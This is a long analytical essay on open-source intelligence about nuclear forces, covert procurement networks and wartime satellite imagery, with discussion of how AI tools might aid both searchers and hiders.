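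Lewis and James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment, suspected a shell game, in which a state builds many silos but puts missiles in only some of them, so that an enemy doesn't know which are loaded. China may therefore not have been trying to hide the silos themselves from Washington. In the late 1970s the United States planned a similar scheme for its MX missile, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. China studied the American plan in the 1980s and chose a cheaper version, digging shallow fake silos to protect its few real ones. The dense grid at Yumen looked much more like the MX plan than like China's older silos, which were far apart.

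A shell game works only if the enemy can see the silos, because a silo nobody knows about absorbs no warheads. Lewis calculated the effect in another podcast, Arms Control Wonk's *A Second Silo Field* (2021). He assumed that the United States fires two warheads at each silo and that each warhead has a 66 percent chance of destroying it, an old published figure for the Minuteman missile. A silo then survives with probability 0.34², or about 12 percent. If all of the roughly 226 silos known at the time held missiles, about 26 missiles would survive. If only 22 did, two or three missiles would survive, and they could still land about eight warheads on the United States. Either way, the attacker would have to use about 450 warheads. In the earlier formula for surviving launchers, *f* equals 1 here because the attacker has located every silo, but the attacker still cannot count on escaping retaliation.

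Acton expected empty silos mainly because of a shortage of plutonium. In September 2021 he told Hickey (2021), in *James Acton on China’s Expanding Nuclear Arsenal*, that China seemed to be producing little or none. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that China's whole military plutonium stock would support perhaps 400 or 500 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2021) were more doubtful about the shell game, since one large field would have been enough for it. Lewis thought the second field supported the idea, because every additional silo made the game work better. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* mentions the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda's suggestion that China could start with a shell game and fill the silos later.

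China's behaviour fits the idea that it expected American satellites to see the silos but did not want to discuss them. In 2019, Kristensen interpreted China's parking of more than 72 launchers in the open at Jilantai as a deliberate display. Yet in July 2021 the Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the situation at Hami, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). Global Times relayed a suggestion that the silos might be foundations for wind turbines.

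### What a closed lid hides

Builders began removing the domes within months. More than 40 were gone by the time the Federation of American Scientists published Korda and Kristensen's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*. Their removal exposed what looked like silo hatches, with roads wide enough for missile transporters. A radar satellite had also imaged the inside of one dome at Yumen through its fabric, though the image showed little beyond the frame of an airlock and some activity in the middle. These images strengthened the case that the structures were silos, but they could not show whether the silos held missiles, because a closed hatch looks the same from above either way.

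An analyst can look for missiles being loaded into silos. At Jilantai, one commercial image seemed to show a missile going into a silo, and another showed a crane working over an open one. But if loading took three hours and a satellite took one picture a day at a random time, it would photograph about one loading in eight. Crews who know when satellites pass could avoid being photographed more often than that. An analyst who saw a canister go in would still have to rule out a dummy, and then watch for the canister's removal.

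The argument over the shell game continued without new evidence to decide it. In *China's Silos*, Cameron (2021) quoted Lewis's admission that "We just don't know" and judged that public evidence could not resolve the argument.

The best information since then has come from the American government. The Pentagon said in its 2024 report on China's military that at least some of the silos held missiles, and in its 2025 report that China had probably loaded more than 100, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. The 2025 report was also the first in which the Pentagon published the locations and layout of the three fields, according to The Washington Times (2025), more than four years after private analysts had done so. Those analysts still had to rely on the Pentagon to learn roughly how many silos were full.

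More than 100 loaded silos is a far higher share than the one in ten Lewis used for his illustration. Up to 220 others may be empty, which could mean that China is playing some version of the shell game or just hasn't finished loading them. Lewis and Eveleth had expected the silos to hold the new DF-41, but the Pentagon thinks the missiles belong to the older DF-31 family.

The remaining secret, which silos are loaded, raises the number of warheads an attacker would need. Under Lewis's assumptions, an attacker who did not know which of the 320 silos held missiles would need 640 warheads to put two on each. If exactly 100 held missiles and the attacker knew which, 200 warheads would be enough, 440 fewer. About 12 missiles would survive in either case.

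A missile in a silo may also lack a warhead. Kristensen (2026) assigns 601 warheads to China's operational forces but thinks that most are in storage and that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026. He considers the figure of 34 quite uncertain, and it rests partly on what American officials have said in private. If it is about right, crews would have to fit warheads to the missiles in at least two-thirds of the loaded silos before using those missiles in a nuclear attack.

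### A suspected missile base in Russia

Identifying the base of a new kind of weapon takes more guesswork than identifying silos, which resemble one another. In September 2024 Reuters reported that Eveleth and Lewis had found a probable launch site for the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed Russian cruise missile. In a Planet image from that July, Eveleth noticed nine launch pads under construction, in three groups behind high earth banks. They were beside a warhead storage site known as Vologda-20, about 475 kilometres north of Moscow.

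The two men reasoned by elimination. The pads seemed to be for a large missile launched from a fixed position, and the Burevestnik was the only such missile they knew Russia was developing. Their reasoning would fail if the pads were for a weapon that Russia has kept secret. Kristensen agreed that the site might be for the Burevestnik but could not confirm it, partly because Russia does not usually keep warheads next to launchers. The evidence that there is an unusual military site near the warhead bunkers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for what it is used for.

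Similar doubts arise about a launcher at Jilantai, in China. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes it as a fixed launcher of an unknown type that appears able to fire several missiles. The launcher seems too shallow for an intercontinental missile, but the institute calls the images inconclusive.

### Counting warheads

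Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are in a bunker, so estimates of a whole arsenal also depend on other evidence. In 2010, Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris combined budget papers, treaty data, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and satellite images to estimate that the United States had 5,100 warheads. They were about to publish when the Obama administration released the official number, 5,113.

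The test was unusually clean because the analysts settled on their number before they could see the actual total. But the country involved publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces, and errors in different parts of the estimate may have cancelled out. China has never released a total that could be used to check estimates of its arsenal.

Estimates of China's arsenal have varied much more. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists announced that China's stockpile appeared to be about 200 warheads, half as large as previously thought. In 2021 Kristensen and Korda put it at about 350, while the Pentagon's most recent published figure was in the low 200s. Differences in timing and in what each side counted explain part of that gap.

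Agreement between published figures can also mislead, because the figures may share sources. The world nuclear tables from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) summarise estimates that the Federation's analysts publish elsewhere, so a journalist who cites both has only one source. The Federation also uses Pentagon statements, and in 2020 the Pentagon credited Kristensen with discovering the silos at Jilantai.

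A notorious overestimate of China's arsenal came from a long study that Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, finished with his students in 2011. They translated Chinese military texts, press reports and blog posts, and examined satellite images, to learn about the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. Chinese media had described about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels, and Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most estimates were a few hundred.

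The tunnels were real, but their length is a poor guide to the number of warheads, because a tunnel can shelter conventional missiles or give a few launchers many places to hide. The high warhead figures had an even weaker basis, as Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced them to internet posts from the 1990s that offered no evidence anyone could check. If China's military plutonium stock in 2021 was enough for 400 or 500 warheads, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate implied, an arsenal of 3,000 would have needed at least six times as much.

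Open-source analysts have also made large underestimates. In 2019 Kristensen put China's arsenal at about 290 warheads. The Defense Intelligence Agency had just predicted that it would at least double within a decade, and he remarked that the agency had a notoriously bad record on such forecasts. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated about 600 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, so the arsenal had doubled in about six years. In early 2021 Kristensen thought China might go on to build "a couple of new silo clusters" at existing bases, although work on the silos at Yumen had already been under way for almost a year.

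The plutonium argument counts heavily against Karber, but it also set too low a limit on China's future arsenal. By 2025 China had more warheads than the 400 or 500 that its old plutonium stock was thought to support. It may have made more plutonium or used less in each warhead, or the estimate of the stock may have been too low. Acton had said in 2021 that the limit could change and that the difference between 400 and 600 warheads would not matter much. But the difference did matter for the shell-game hypothesis, because a supposed shortage of warheads was the main reason to expect most silos to stay empty.

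Warhead design is even harder to see from outside. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a larger arsenal, argues that the Federation and others have greatly underestimated how advanced Chinese warheads are. It relies on a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who says he had unique access to Chinese testing data. If Zhang is right, he used that access to correct an error that satellite images could not have revealed.

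### What AI adds to the search

AI would help most with the part of the 2021 search that Eveleth did block by block. The University of Missouri experiment on air-defence sites gives a rough idea of how much time it could save. At the pace of the experiment's experienced analysts, searching all of China by eye would take one person about 6,500 hours, or more than three working years. The Missouri software would need about 1,400 hours of computing, which could be split among many machines, and people could review its detections in about 76 hours. These figures depend on false alarms being as common everywhere as in south-eastern China, and on domes being about as easy to recognise as launch pads.

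Savings like that could let a small group repeat the search every month without waiting for a rumour. Software that compared new images with old ones would also have had a good chance of detecting the start of work at Yumen, which Lewis and Eveleth at first overlooked.

Searching less ground also saves effort. Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, studied the geography of the three known fields to work out where China might put more. If terrain rules out half the country, the number of false alarms also falls by about half. But if the builders choose a different kind of place next time, the search would miss the new silos.

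A detector trained to spot silos by the inflatable domes over them would have missed the first 11 shelters at Yumen, which were solid sheds. Software that flags any large new construction would avoid this problem, but it would also flag mines, solar farms and wind turbines, which a person would have to rule out, as Lewis and Eveleth did.

Language models estimating warhead numbers could do in days the kind of translation that occupied Karber's students. They might also repeat his mistake on a larger scale, because an unsupported number can look well attested when many websites have copied it. An agent estimating an arsenal would need to trace each figure to its original source, as Kulacki did, and discard those without evidence.

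## Covert weapons programs and the purchases that give them away

Long before a nuclear-armed state builds silos, it must produce material for warheads, usually with some equipment bought abroad. A government that starts a weapons program in secret must hide this work for years or risk sanctions, sabotage or air strikes by other states. Open data exposes some stages much better than others.

### What each stage exposes

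Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, or it can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this work produces detectable emissions or needs large, visible plants. Weaponization, the final step of turning the material into a bomb that a missile or aircraft can deliver, can take place in small laboratories or scattered buildings. A nuclear test is hard to hide from seismic and radiation sensors, but it gives late warning because a state that tests already has a working device.

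Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons, but it can miss plants that a state never declares. An extensive secret program in Iraq came to light in 1991, and inspectors had missed most of it. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives it broader inspection rights in states that accept the protocol.

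The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes states that hide a weapons program from states that "hedge", which build enrichment plants legally as part of a civilian program and put off deciding whether to make a bomb. Satellite images can show a hedging state's plant in great detail, but not what its leaders intend to do with it.

### The burned building at Natanz

Outsiders may not know what a particular building is for, even at a well-known site. Early on 2 July 2020, a fire and an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Iran's atomic energy organisation called the building an "industrial shed" still under construction.

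Independent analysts contradicted this the same day, according to an AP report (Gambrell, 2020). Fabian Hinz of the Middlebury Institute compared satellite images with an Iranian state television programme about a new centrifuge facility and found that the burned building was that facility. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, reached the same conclusion. It had identified the building from satellite images while it was under construction. According to VOA (2020), the institute also matched Iran's photograph of the damage, released that morning, to the site on Google Earth. Data from a US government satellite that detects fires placed the fire in a corner of the compound at about 2 a.m.

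By 6 July Iran had confirmed significant damage to a new centrifuge assembly centre and said the loss could slow its production of advanced centrifuges, according to DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire* (2020). Open-source analysts of nuclear programs rarely get such quick confirmation from the state they are watching.

The cause was much harder to establish. Commercial images showed debris hundreds of feet from the building, and Hinz told Brumfiel (2020), in *Satellite Images Reveal Damage At Iranian Nuclear Facility*, that an explosion inside it was very likely. On 8 July, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, judged the main hall probably beyond repair and pointed to a possible crater at its north-west corner. A day later, after pairing a new image with earlier ones taken from different angles to get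 a three-dimensional view, they thought the "crater" looked more like a pile of rubble. Their *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2020) placed the blast just inside the building, perhaps near a buried gas pipe, and left open whether an accident, a bomb or a cyberattack had caused it.

The analysts worked quickly because they could compare the new pictures with old images and a television programme, and none of these accounts attributes any of the work to AI. Iran had already shown the facility on television, and IAEA inspectors were monitoring Natanz, so the secret the analysts exposed was how much Iran had lost. That could interest a saboteur who wanted to know whether an attack had worked, but it would not have helped one choose the target.

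### Following the purchases

States with young nuclear programs often can't make all the precision parts they need, and even experienced ones may find it cheaper to buy some abroad. Many of these parts are "dual-use" goods such as valves, machine tools and pressure gauges, which factories and hospitals also buy. Exporting countries restrict the most sensitive ones. A buyer who expects a refusal can order through a front company to hide its identity and route the goods through a third country.

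Most shipments, legal or not, generate paperwork. A bill of lading records who sent the goods, who received them and roughly what they were, and for some countries anyone can buy this information in bulk. Searching it for sensitive goods works badly. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) found that customs categories are too broad to pick out nuclear-related shipments. A record might mention a lathe without giving the precision that would make it subject to export controls.

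Following the companies works better. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) describes how C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, did this for Pakistan. C4ADS started with 55 companies known to have bought for Pakistani nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. In more than 4 million trade records, it found 955 foreign suppliers that had shipped goods to them. Only 33 had supplied two or more of the 55. C4ADS then looked at who else in Pakistan bought from those 33 and checked these customers' goods, addresses and corporate ties. It identified 46 companies that seemed likely to be buying for the nuclear program but that no export-control authority had listed.

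Requiring a supplier to have two known customers excludes many that sold to one by chance, though a large distributor of laboratory equipment could easily have two. Third countries also mattered in the results. Hong Kong companies sent only about 1.5 percent of the shipments to known and high-risk buyers, but 73 percent of those Hong Kong shipments came from the suppliers at the centre of the network.

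India had no comparable public list of buyers, so C4ADS used more than 40,000 public tenders, in which government facilities invite companies to bid for work. The tenders revealed 222 contractors for seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection, though the contracts were not necessarily illicit. The Indian state had published these tenders itself, and a government that wanted to hide its contractors could stop publishing them.

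One of the best-documented networks linked Pakistan with the United Arab Emirates. In March 2020 the US Commerce Department put two companies, Pegasus in the Emirates and NESTACC in Pakistan, on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods to them. The department did not say the two were connected, but the Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* shows from open records that they were. Pegasus had been sending NESTACC large volumes of dual-use goods since at least 2014. NESTACC's owner had registered his company's web address with an email account associated with Pegasus, and had once owned Pegasus's web address.

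The network soon replaced the listed companies. A new supplier, Odyssey, received its Emirati business licence in May 2020, and the manager of Pegasus was one of its shareholders. Odyssey sent more than 80 shipments to Genesis, a Pakistani company that imported goods to the same address as NESTACC. The Commerce Department listed Odyssey in February 2022. A month later, another Emirati supplier, Taantu, was set up, with a website on the same Pakistani server as the others. It sent Genesis over 40 shipments in the second half of that year. In June 2023, neither Genesis nor Taantu was on the Entity List.

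The evidence for a single network is strong, because trade, company and internet records all point to it. But exposure did not stop the purchases. Setting up another trading company costs little, so the buyers could partly hide their activity again within months of each listing. They were easy to find again because they kept the same people, building and server. Replacing these too would have cost more and made the network much harder to follow.

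The government also had information that outsiders lacked. It listed Pegasus partly because the company gave false information when American officials checked where goods had ended up. Margolin and Bukharin (2020) published C4ADS's findings on Pegasus and NESTACC on the day of the listing, after several months of monitoring. Open data allowed private researchers to find the companies, but it is unclear how much the government learned from the researchers.

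Everyone already knew that Pakistan had nuclear weapons and bought equipment abroad. Margolin warns that a program nobody suspects would probably be much harder to detect, since there would be no list of known buyers to start from. Goods smuggled across a border without paperwork would not appear in the records.

### Machine learning on shipping records

C4ADS did much of the Pakistan work by hand. It then partnered with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), another American non-profit, to test whether machine learning could speed up such searches. *Signals in the Noise* reports the results for two models designed for different tasks.

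One model searched for shipments by companies already on official lists, including shipments recorded under variant spellings of their names. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and it used addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. In one week's batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts checked them in about an hour and rejected two, so about 96 percent of the flags were correct. The model wrongly flagged roughly one in 3,000 shipments by unlisted companies. In other tests, it found up to twice as many shipments by listed companies as conventional screening did.

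These figures do not include a miss rate. To measure that, someone would have had to check the other 6,133 shipments by hand. The model was also poor at finding companies that were not on the lists, the ones an investigator of a secret program would most want to find.

The other model, meant to find such companies, was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained it on all shipments except those by companies with reported links to the weapons program. When they ran it on the full set, it rebuilt ordinary shipments well and unfamiliar ones badly. Analysts then looked at unknown companies whose shipments produced errors as large as those of known suspects. They drew 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data. While the study was still under way, the Commerce Department listed four of the companies the model had picked out.

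If those four were among the 50 leads, at least 8 percent of the leads were good. The true share may be higher, possibly much higher, because the government doesn't list every guilty company. The training method also has a weakness, because the "normal" examples included every buyer nobody had yet suspected, and the model learned to treat those buyers' shipments as ordinary. Known suspects looked strange partly because the researchers had kept them out of the training data.

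Still, one of the leads suggests that the autoencoder could find companies that people following known suppliers would miss. The company was about half an hour from an enrichment plant and had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring instruments. It did not appear online or in company registries, and it had no recorded trade with any known suspect. During the study, the Commerce Department took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

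False alarms matter less here than in a search for mobile launchers. An analyst can check dozens of shipments in an hour, and a good lead may stay useful for months. Even a model whose leads were wrong nine times out of ten would save a lot of work, as long as nobody treated them as proof.

### How inspectors use AI

The IAEA combines commercial satellite images, which anyone with enough money could buy, with access that no private analyst has, including cameras inside nuclear plants. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

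So far AI mainly helps the inspectors sort this material. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains that the IAEA applies machine learning to satellite images and scientific publications to check whether a state has declared all its nuclear activities. It also warns that someone could use AI to fake such evidence. The agency itself reports that AI helps it analyze data and review surveillance video. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) point out in *FatCat* that the need for this help is growing because the volume of footage is straining the agency's resources.

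The European Union's nuclear inspectorate has a similar problem. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that cuts the number of video events inspectors must review by 98 percent and still catches everything that matters. The tool's value depends on the second claim, since one missed event could be the removal of nuclear material.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has denied that his agency blindly follows an AI platform. According to Citizen Portal, he said that AI filters the information and inspectors draw the conclusions.

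Events in Iran show how much depends on those inspectors. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a year after the attacks, Iran had still not told the agency how much of the uranium had survived or where it was. Grossi was still asking for access to the key sites in late October 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (nuclear-news, 2026).

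That much uranium would take up only about 23 litres as solid metal. Even in the bulkier chemical form that enrichment plants use, it would fit on a truck. Satellites can show that bombs hit a plant or that trucks visited a tunnel, but not whether a sealed container inside is full. Grossi said the first task of any visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

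### A model of hiding and finding

Whether AI will make secret programs easier or harder to find depends on how much it helps each side. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race. They call it a heuristic framework for organising the problem, and say that it is not meant to predict anything. Its central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index,

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where *P* is a proliferator's ability to evade detection and *D* is the world's ability to detect. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index starts at −30, which means that detection is well ahead. The units are arbitrary.

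Evasion grows along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling of 120:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

The growth rate *g* is 0.23 a year if AI progress levels off, 0.33 if it continues steadily, and 1.19 if it is explosive. Detection improves in steps, to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7. In a "moonshot" version, governments invest early and detection reaches 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3, and 82 in year 6.

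The model converts the index into a probability of detection, which falls as evasion improves relative to detection but never drops below 10 percent. The assumed rate of secret attempts by states is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. In a further variation, attempts become up to four times as frequent once evasion has a large lead, because more states are tempted to try. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

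| AI progress | Ordinary detection upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels off | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Steady | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Explosive | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless evasion improves extremely fast. If it does, they would rely more on restricting the technology and on reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

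Most of these results follow from how long evasion is ahead of detection. The formula is so steep that a 10-point lead cuts the chance of detection to about 12 percent. With ordinary upgrades, evasion overtakes detection after about 6.3, 4.4 or 1.1 years, depending on the growth rate. Multiplying the remaining years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 percent chance of escape gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 undetected attempts, which almost exactly match the article's results. The moonshot does little in the explosive case because it delays the crossover by only about four months. Evasion must eventually overtake detection in every scenario because it can climb to 120, while detection stops at 59 or 82.

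The starting point is also too favourable to detection. Allison and Herzog chose the formula's slope to reflect the IAEA's target of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions, but at −30 the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99 percent, which is hard to reconcile with what inspectors missed in Iraq. They also say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the explosive scenarios, but their equation gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

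### Does AI favour the hider?

The model assumes that AI helps concealment faster than it helps detection. Allison and Herzog argue that companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and that a state could use it in place of scarce experts. Detection equipment, by contrast, is specialised, expensive and slow to win approval. They acknowledge that others are less worried, including the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already so widespread that most governments will have people who can use it.

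Allison and Herzog may be right that AI would give states better expertise, but that would not necessarily help them hide a weapons program. AI advice would help most with design work, which outsiders can already barely see. It would do more for concealment if it let a state produce fissile material in smaller plants or without foreign parts. Allison and Herzog think AI and 3D printing might make this possible, but they cite no program that has done it. Their growth rates don't measure concealment either. The explosive rate is based on how fast some AI capabilities double, and the slowest is based partly on the spread of commercial satellite imagery, which helps those searching for covert programs.

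General-purpose AI also helps the searchers, for example by translating tenders and matching company names. Experts have not settled whether AI helps the searchers or the hiders more. In 2021, *Signals in the Noise* suggested that it might one day be impossible to hide a weapons program. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for NTI and reported in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that new technology was undermining confidence that anyone could find one. Neither conclusion is based on a measured detection rate.

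The model's other main assumption is that detection improves in occasional jumps. Allison and Herzog say these jumps have historically followed crises, and they have good examples. Cold War fears led to the first American spy satellites, the discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data. But commercial satellites have improved fairly steadily because customers pay for them, and C4ADS and NTI developed their trade models without a new scandal to prompt them.

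The assumption fits legal powers better than it fits data or software. Governments rarely grant inspectors new rights until something has gone wrong, and a better algorithm cannot get inspectors into a closed site. Inspectors can also lose access, but the model doesn't allow for this because its detection score never falls. In Iran, inspectors knew much less about the enriched uranium in October 2026 than they had 16 months earlier.

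## Military deployments before and during war

Armies and air forces are much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory. Tens of thousands of soldiers need tents, fuel and field hospitals, and many combat aircraft stand in the open because bases lack shelters for them. Commercial images have shown these forces in great detail. It is less clear how much an opponent gains from such images. The best evidence comes from the 2026 war in which Iran fought the United States and Israel.

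### Russian troops around Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrew some of them, and began a larger build-up that autumn. Commercial satellites recorded both build-ups. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026) reprints one of the images, which shows short-range Iskander missiles at a training area in Belarus on 30 January 2022, less than four weeks before the invasion.

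Governments could see the forces but disagreed about what Russia meant to do with them. Moscow denied any plan to invade. Officials in Kyiv and several other European capitals doubted that an all-out attack was coming, while Washington, which also had secret intelligence, predicted one. Images could not reveal Russia's intent, because a state moves much the same tanks to frighten a neighbour into concessions as it does to attack. The spring build-up had also ended without an invasion, so an analyst relying on precedent would have wrongly expected this one to end the same way.

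### MizarVision's labelled images

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, combines satellite images with ship and aircraft signals and uses AI to mark the military equipment it finds. It has fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. The Chinese government owns 5.5 percent of it, and it holds a certificate that suppliers to China's military need. By May 2026 it had been posting about American forces for two years, according to The Star's *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* (2026).

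The first large batch of images from the Middle East reportedly appeared on 20 February 2026. On 24 February MizarVision showed where Patriot air-defence systems stood at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. On 27 February it posted the positions of dozens of aircraft there. Satellite images from the same day showed about 11 American F-22 fighters at Ovda Air Base in Israel. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran struck Prince Sultan less than 48 hours after the 27 February post and fatally wounded an American service member.

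The labels gave the types and numbers of aircraft and the locations of ships, radars and air defences. In *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*, Duveiller (2026), of the French Institute of International Relations, says the labels also covered hangars, fuel depots and troop concentrations. MizarVision also posted what it said were the positions of two aircraft carriers, the USS Gerald R. Ford and the USS Abraham Lincoln, and the routes of American bombers flying from a British air base. The Wall Street Journal said in a report published in To Vima that it could not verify these claims.

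MizarVision does not disclose where it gets its images. A Washington Post report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, found that some seemed to come from Western companies, including Vantor and Airbus. Vantor replied that it sells no images to Chinese entities. Airbus disputed similar claims by an American congressman. Planet had checked the wartime posts and said none of the images came from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, believes that MizarVision buys many of its images from Chinese operators such as Jilin-1. If so, Planet's later decision to withhold its images of the region would not have stopped the posts.

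The origin of the images also affects whether the posts count as open-source intelligence. China's foreign ministry says the images came from open channels. Michael Dahm, of George Washington University's Elliott School, finds it suspicious that a company would give away such a valuable product for so long, and thinks China's government or military may be behind the posts. If so, a state would have chosen what to photograph and when to publish it, and the posts would be little evidence of what a private company could do alone.

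American officials and intelligence experts disagree about how dangerous such companies are. MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up before the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". Yet the operation caught Beijing off guard, which some analysts take as a sign that these firms exaggerate. Alternatively, MizarVision may have seen the ships but, like observers of the Russian build-up, been unable to tell what the government that sent them planned to do.

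### The American assessment

On 5 April 2026 Zwartz and Calderwood reported for Australia's ABC News that American intelligence believed MizarVision's posts were helping Iran choose targets. Their main source, who worked in the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who run its missile forces, were monitoring the posts, and that equipment identified in them later "clearly became targets". The posts would have helped the Guards rank targets by importance.

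A second American official confirmed that the classified assessment existed. That makes the report more credible, but it adds no independent evidence that the assessment is correct. The DIA has not published its reasoning. It may have intercepted Iranian messages about the posts, or it may have noticed that strikes followed the posts, which would be much weaker evidence.

In May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies for helping Iran. According to its notice, *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), MizarVision "published open-source images" of American military activity. The department said that The Earth Eye, which sells satellites to foreign customers, provided images to Iran, and that Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin-1 satellites, collected images at Iran's request. It accused the companies as a group of enabling strikes,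 but its description of MizarVision does not mention Iran using the posts.

### What Iran hit

The Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites (*Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer). The Post's reporters began with 128 satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media. They compared these with lower-resolution European images and, where possible, Planet's images, and excluded 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images, although fake images of the war were also circulating. A separate search of Planet's images added ten structures to the count.

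The count stops at 14 April and is probably too low. Where the reporters lacked a sharp image, they counted one damaged structure even if several seemed to have been hit. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, saw no stray craters in the images and called the attacks precise. But Iran chose which images to release, and the count leaves out the missiles and drones that American forces shot down.

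Of the 228 items, 217 (about 95 percent) were structures such as barracks, hangars, gyms and fuel stores, few of which can move. The other 11 were equipment, though this count may miss some aircraft. The Iranian images showed one damaged refuelling plane at Prince Sultan, but *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (The Irish Times, 2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, reports five.

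Politics may explain some of Iran's choice of targets. More than half of the damage was at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait. An American official suggested that Iran hit the two countries hard because they had let the United States launch attacks from their territory, which Iran would not have needed satellite imagery to know.

### Iran's other sources

Iran also had its own high-resolution satellite images. According to leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times obtained, the Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of TEE-01B, a Chinese-built satellite already in orbit. Its resolution is about half a metre, compared with an estimated 5 metres for the Guards' best previous satellite. They could operate it through ground stations outside Iran, which American and Israeli forces could not easily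 bomb.

The documents list coordinates with times, so they show which places Iranian commanders wanted to photograph. That makes them stronger evidence than a public post that happened to come before a strike. They also show that Iran was getting images nobody else could see, so this was not open-source intelligence, although Iran had bought the satellite commercially.

Russia also seems to have helped Iran. In March, Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues reported for CNN that Russia was giving Iran the locations of American troops, ships and aircraft, mostly as satellite images. Two officials familiar with American intelligence told Kim and Madhani (2026) much the same. The Middle East Institute notes that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia had been aiding Iran.

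A Ukrainian intelligence assessment lists at least 24 Russian satellite surveys between 21 and 31 March, covering 46 sites in 11 countries, according to Reuters in The Algemeiner's *Russia Supplies Iran With Cyber Support, Spy Imagery to Hone Attacks* (2026). Five were over King Khalid Military City in Saudi Arabia, apparently in search of parts of a THAAD missile-defence system. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian help to Iran, and Reuters could not confirm the document. However, two other security sources told Reuters that Russia had shared images with Iran.

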